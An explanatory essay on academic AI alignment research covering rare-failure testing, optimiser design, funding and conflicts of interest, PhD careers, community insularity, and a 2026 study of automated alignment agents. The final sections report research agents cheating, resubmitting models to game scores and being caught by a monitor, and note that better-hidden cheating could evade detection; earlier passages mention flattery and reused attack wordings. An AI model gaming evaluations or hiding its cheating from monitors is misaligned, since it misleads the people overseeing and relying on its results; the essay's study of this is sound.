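Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million questions. At 100 million questions a day, it would give 100 dangerous answers a day, but a company that asks 10,000 test questions has only about a 1% chance of seeing any. A chatbot that fails ten times as often would still pass the same test about 90% of the time, so the company can't tell which model is safer.

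A test without failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. With 10,000 tests, this limit is 0.03%, which is 300 times the true rate. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

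One standard way round this is to test the risky cases separately. Suppose one question in 10,000 is a request for something dangerous, and the chatbot fails on 1% of those and on nothing else. If the company tests 10,000 dangerous requests, it should see about 100 failures, enough to put the failure rate for such requests between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Since only one question in 10,000 is dangerous, the overall failure rate is about one in a million, an estimate that takes 10,000 tests instead of 3 million.

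The shortcut fails if the chatbot also goes wrong on questions that nobody thought were risky. It also assumes that questions arrive more or less at random, but an attacker can search for a wording that works and reuse it, as the program that beat KataGo did with its trick. Jiang's method could therefore help most with accidents and with comparing models.

### Predicting where training will end up

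At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Ganguli also received funding for interpretability in the 2022 call.

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. It resembles a ball rolling over hilly ground, where height stands for the model's error. Most optimisers act as though there were friction, so the ball slows and comes to rest in a valley. There are many valleys, and it is hard to predict which one the ball will end up in.

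Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball doesn't lose energy and so keeps moving. The chance of finding it in a given place follows a known formula.

This could matter for alignment because two valleys may be equally low. The chatbot might learn to assess business plans in one and to praise them all in the other, which is simpler and might earn the same ratings in training. If the formula gave the second valley an 80% chance, researchers would know this before training began and could look for a change that lowered it. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test whether they can steer training in this way, towards more complicated solutions that are aligned and away from simpler ones that aren't.

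The Stanford researchers first have to show that the method works on models of a useful size. The formula describes parameters, so somebody would still have to recognise which ones make a chatbot honest. Researchers can't yet do that reliably for a large model, so the project may depend on progress in interpretability, Ganguli's other field.

### Smaller sources

A group can also apply to several smaller programmes. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes a 2026 call from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Schmidt Sciences also supports Florian Tramèr in Zurich, and had already given three Ohio State professors $500,000 for AI safety research. UK AISI has a Challenge Fund for universities and non-profits. ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

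The Cooperative AI Foundation supports doctoral students who study how AI agents interact. It chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. All 14 get a budget for computing and conferences, but only those in the top 1% of applicants, which must mean two or three people, get help with living costs.

| Funder | What the money is for | Amount |
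|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Interpretability research on deception | $300,000 to $1 million |
| UK AISI's Challenge Fund | Projects at universities and non-profits | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| CIFAR | Four Canadian Alignment Project grants | CAD 165,000 each for a year |
| ARIA | A contribution to the Alignment Project | Unspecified |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Living costs for its top-ranked fellows | Up to $40,000 a year for three years |
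| Microsoft | A gift to NYU's Alignment Research Group | $25,000 |
| Mace AI | One doctoral student at Virginia | One year's support |

Few of these grants could support a whole group. A professor who wanted to pay two students and a postdoc for five years would have to apply for and win several in succession.

### Whether funders steer the research

Funders influence which research gets done by publishing rules about what they will pay for. NSF wouldn't fund research on adversaries. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) excludes formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification, "for now". A group that proves things about robots could therefore apply to NSF but not to Schmidt Sciences, while the reverse was true for Tramèr's group. These restrictions do little harm as long as several funders have different rules, but the end of the NSF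 programme leaves researchers in formal verification with one fewer option.

Money's effect on what an individual professor thinks about is harder to show. The NSF programme mostly attracted people from fields that already worked with safety specifications, so it may have funded their existing work more than it changed their direction. The Alignment Project is more directly involved in shaping research, since each shortlisted team spends four weeks revising its proposal with a sponsor. Newcomers probably need the help, but a team seeking £1 million is unlikely to tell its sponsor that the institute has the wrong priorities.

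Funding from AI companies raises a different worry, because many of these researchers study the companies' products. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund can support.

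This is believable because UK AISI had settled the two questions and closed applications months before OpenAI's announcement. If the reviewers had already ranked the proposals, the extra money could only have funded projects further down the list, about 12 of average size. OpenAI may have promised the money well before announcing it, but it still joined too late to set the topics. Anthropic and Amazon, however, were backers from the start.

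The topics suit the companies, since both of the institute's questions are about AI systems that misbehave, not companies that release them too early. OpenAI also says it wants outsiders to do conceptual and theoretical work, because companies are better placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing. That division of labour is sensible, but it means that only the companies examine their own best models, which Bau has complained about.

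Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made a broader case against corporate money in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They argue that such funding can improve a company's image, influence the questions scientists ask and help the company find sympathetic experts. The comparison shows how funding could influence research, but not that any particular grant changed a result. It also fits a direct gift, such as Microsoft's to NYU, better than a pooled fund, where a government institute stands between the company and the professor.

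A more immediate concern is possible conflicts of interest on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Its members include Bengio, whose organization LawZero won one of the 60 grants, and Kolter, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In describing the selection, UK AISI mentions reviewers and a moderation board but no role for the advisers, so there may have been no conflict in practice. The institute could settle this by publishing who assessed which proposals, or at least who had to recuse themselves.

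DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, made almost the opposite complaint, calling £27 million a "rounding error" next to the money going into AI development and questioning how seriously the companies take the project. At the time, OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and its grant was less than a thousandth of one per cent of that. Withdrawing the grant would make no noticeable difference to OpenAI but would affect the researchers immediately.

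Coefficient Giving probably has more influence over academic alignment research than any company does. It helped start Berkeley's centre, and far more conference papers on AI safety acknowledge it than any other philanthropic funder. Its staff also seek out projects. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for fellows to work with them, lists conversations to "pitch" neglected topics to possible grantees and help with writing future calls for proposals.

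Nobody had to hide this, because the foundation intended to change what researchers work on. It also doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than OpenAI to prefer a reassuring result.

The foundation's mistakes could spread to the whole field. If its staff underrate an idea, a professor has few other places to seek funding for it, and one who disagrees with the foundation's view of AI risk has a reason to keep quiet. The best protection would be a second funder of similar size with different opinions. The Alignment Project came closest, with more money in one round than Open Philanthropy's 2022 call, but it has no second round planned for 2026.

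## Doctorates, fellowships and jobs at AI companies

University groups spend much of the money they raise on students and postdocs who will leave within a few years. About two-thirds of people who complete AI doctorates in the United States and Canada take jobs at companies, although the share has fallen since 2022. The main surveys cover AI or computing as a whole, so they can't show whether people who study alignment make the same choice.

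### Where new doctorates go

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 21% of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities went into industry in 2004. By 2020 almost 70% did, and companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. Companies could spend far more on computing and staff, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that this was pricing academics out of the field.

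Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) extends the figures to 2024. These are shares of the graduates who took a job in one of the three sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The number of graduates joining companies hardly changed after 2022, while the number taking academic jobs nearly doubled. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, a fear Fortune (2025) had reported when companies were offering AI graduates huge pay packages. But the academic jobs probably include many short postdocs, whose holders may still leave for a company, and a count of graduates can't show whether companies are hiring the best ones.

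Academia's gains may also have ended. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers 2024–25 graduates. Among new doctorates in all of computing, not just AI, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025.

According to the Computing Research Association, American departments responding to the survey didn't know what kind of job 578 of their 2,093 graduates had taken. Of the other 1,515, 62% had gone to industry. The share of all graduates who did so could be from 45%, if none of the 578 joined a company, to 72%, if all of them did. Some departments don't answer the survey at all. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the average response rate among American institutions at 73%.

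For alignment there are only short lists, such as the Berkeley centre's list of 15 former doctoral students, five of whom went to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Five of the 21 groups listed at the start have a lead professor with a role at an AI company. These numbers are too small to show whether alignment researchers leave universities more often than their colleagues.

### A doctorate or a fellowship

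Fellowship programmes such as MATS, which pair newcomers with mentors, offer a much quicker way into safety research.

| | American computing doctorate | MATS fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About five years | Some months |
| Selection | 5,955 offers for 47,267 applications in 2025 | Nearly as competitive as Harvard |
| Supervision | A professor, with help from postdocs and older students | A mentor, often from another organisation |
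| Usual output | Several papers and a thesis | One project, sometimes a paper |
| Qualification | Doctorate | None |

Computing departments made about one offer for every eight applications, but people apply to several departments, so an applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is higher. MATS has become much harder to get into. Its applications grew about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

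The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But the stipend lasts for years, while a fellow has to find another position within months.

It is hard to say how much a doctorate or a fellowship helps people get jobs later, because those who get into Berkeley, MIT or MATS might have found work in AI safety anyway. A fellowship can't replace a doctorate for anyone who wants to become a professor. Many people could do both, using a fellowship to find out whether they like research before they commit five years to a doctorate.

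### The case for universities

Adam Gleave, who finished a doctorate at Berkeley before running FAR.AI, thinks people entering AI safety undervalue the degree. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend it in particular for research leads, who think of new projects, decide which are worth trying and work out what to do with the results. For someone who mainly wants to get good at running experiments, they recommend an engineering job on a strong team.

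They mainly argue that a supervisor gives students faster feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, so a person working alone might learn how ten ideas turned out in five years. A student who took one idea a week to a supervisor could hear an expert's opinion on more than 200 ideas in the same time, along with the reasons for each opinion. These opinions are only predictions, so the student needs a supervisor who predicts well.

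A doctorate also offers unusual freedom. With three to five years of funding and a relaxed supervisor, a student can try two or more risky research programmes. Companies and non-profits often expect junior staff to work on someone else's programme. Students also have to write for the wider machine-learning community, which helps their work reach people outside AI safety.

Gleave and colleagues admit that a doctorate does little to teach students whether a project matters for safety, that many students have poor mental health, and that supervisors vary greatly. One reader objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and deliberately obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid supervisors who encourage this, but replied that even an ordinary doctorate teaches useful habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with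 different random seeds and reporting the uncertainty. He often finds these habits missing from safety research by people without that training.

David Krueger made a different argument in 2021, when he had just accepted a post at Cambridge. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he estimated that a professor could train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. He also thought professors were in a better position to speak out, because tenure protects them when they criticise AI companies and other academics may distrust a company's employees. He believed that reducing existential risk from AI would probably take radical regulation, which companies were unlikely to support if it threatened their business.

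Krueger's figure of ten researchers in five years looks optimistic for most professors. According to the Computing Research Association, the median department awarded 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, a rate of a little over two every five years. Krueger may also have been counting postdocs and master's students, and a popular supervisor at a leading university has more students than most.

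The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, disagreed with Krueger for another reason. It argued that good research might expand the field more than mentoring by giving other people new problems to work on, and that students can get general training from a professor in any branch of machine learning. It found the argument about speaking out more persuasive.

### Computing, supervisors and time

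Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. But Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. In 2021 Krueger had suggested that professors work on small test problems, collaborate with companies or lobby for public money. These approaches work for some subjects. The NYU debate experiments and AgentDojo needed little special access, but the best evidence that debate improves training came from Google DeepMind.

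Supervisors are also scarce. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academia was "not hurting for students". In 2024 she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that the demand for advisers had pushed some language researchers into interpretability. A student may get a supervisor who is new to the subject, but Gleave says students also learn from postdocs, older students and reviewers. He concedes that a job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a doctorate in a weak department where nobody works on safety. The shortage strengthens Krueger's case for becoming a professor.

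The hardest objection to answer is that powerful AI may arrive before a student graduates. Suppose human safety research will stop being useful in *T* years, and a doctorate takes five of them. Let *k* be how much more a research lead contributes each year than someone who starts a job immediately. If the student's work during the degree counts for nothing, the doctorate is the better choice only when

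*k* × (*T* − 5) > *T*, or *k* > *T* / (*T* − 5).

A lead has to be at least 1.3 times as useful with 20 years left, twice as useful with ten, and six times as useful with six. The real thresholds are lower because doctoral students run most of a group's experiments, so they contribute before they graduate. With less than five years left, the only benefit is the work they do as students.

Krueger thought academia would be clearly better if powerful AI was more than five to ten years away. He was pessimistic about preventing a catastrophe if it came sooner, so he preferred to plan for the case where his work could make a difference. The first five of those years have now passed, and he is still training researchers. A student who starts in autumn 2026 will finish in about 2031 and will be making the same bet with far more capable AI already in use.

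### Whether safety research has become insular

Some safety researchers avoid academic publishing and instead post their results on LessWrong, a discussion site, or the more selective Alignment Forum. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that the field has become insular as a result. Many of its members live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, depend on the same few donors and are friends or partners. They can exchange ideas quickly, but they may mistake agreement among themselves for evidence.

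Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, whose researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. These critics take the risk of scheming seriously but worry that a close-knit group of believers will over-interpret ambiguous behaviour.

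A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release, mostly looking for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. He spoke anonymously and described only one company, but scientists have a reason to avoid work that their employer may not let them publish.

Defenders of the forums say peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time for writing. Gleave says researchers have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference starts. Reviews can also be poor, because reviewing is hard and unpaid,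 and some academics hand it to ChatGPT.

Although these are good reasons to post a preprint first, they do little to justify skipping peer review afterwards. The KataGo researchers posted a preprint, and after Go players objected to its attack, they found a more convincing one before the peer-reviewed paper appeared at ICML. Outsiders can therefore do some of a reviewer's job by criticizing work quickly, but only if they read it and can respond. Researchers have to win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, even if they work on alignment professionally.

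Slow review may not be the main reason researchers outside academia didn't publish at conferences. In 2023 Krueger listed the explanations they had given him, and only the last has much to do with speed: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

The charge of insularity applies more to this community than to safety research in general. Most safety papers at the 2026 conferences had no link to the organisations and funders included in the conference count, so much of the field already publishes through peer review.

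### Automated researchers and 28 human ones

Early in 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. Chen was on a fellowship at Anthropic, Wen was at Berkeley and Kirchner worked for Anthropic.

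They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests, and found three to five public tests for each. Small open-weight models served as the patients. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research, which other agents have compiled, and the results so far.
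2. It proposes a training method and writes a short paper describing it, without results.
3. A monitoring model checks the code. The method may not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the model and shares the result with the other agents.

The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closes. If a model starts at *b* and ends at *s*, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the score is (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). Going from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, of the gap.

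The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each person had already written a paper on one of the ten and had up to eight hours to work. They couldn't test or revise their ideas. The research team implemented each idea and trained the model on it three times.

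For each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Each of these methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic illustrates the difference with deception, comparing the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average of six people's ideas, which closed 20%. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which is a much smaller lead.

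Chen and colleagues don't regard the result as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If all the methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of 150 scores would be about 13 points too high, compared with about 6 points for the highest of six.

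The scoring rule also disadvantaged anyone who had only one try. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction, which an agent could have made in the next round.

On deception, the best human idea and the best automated one were basically the same. A small model may answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia but switch to "Sydney" when a user insists on it. Both methods trained the model to keep the answer it would give without pressure. They differed mainly in the details, so at least here the agents' advantage seems to have been the chance to refine the idea.

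The agents occasionally cheated. A monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and none of them became a reported result. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Claude models did the research, looked for cheating and ran the simulated conversations used as a further test, so they may share blind spots. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating could also be harder to catch.

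### What agents would change for students

The agents cost about $4 an hour each, excluding GPUs. Running five of them for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 the team would pay a human researcher for eight hours at $150 an hour. The code is public, so a university group could use it too. A thesis whose main contribution is a few extra points on an existing test will become harder to justify.

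Students also learn from that kind of work. Gleave advises them to start with other people's ideas and move on to their own after a year or two. If agents take over these early projects, supervisors will need another way to teach judgement. Agents could help with this too. Students could predict how well each method will do before seeing its score, and get feedback in hours instead of months.

The agents started with failures that people had defined, tests they had built and papers they had written, so the study doesn't show that agents can manage without human research. Of the agents' methods for flattery, 98% used the same published technique. When the team removed the literature review, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, but the team tried this only once.

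Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. This suggests the agents didn't need a person to choose their direction. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both sets of agents had read the same papers.

The study also does not cover problems without a reliable test. For example, no benchmark can settle whether the assumptions behind Yoshua Bengio's safety proof are true, so a high-scoring agent would be little help there. Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such problems could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then release a dangerous model, wrongly believing they had made it safe.

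Rare failures are another gap, since agents can't improve a score that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest better ways of estimating such risks and cite a 2026 paper that He He of NYU co-wrote. Students could work on estimation, or on finding new failures and building tests for them. But these projects can take years to produce a result, a serious drawback for students who need several papers to graduate.
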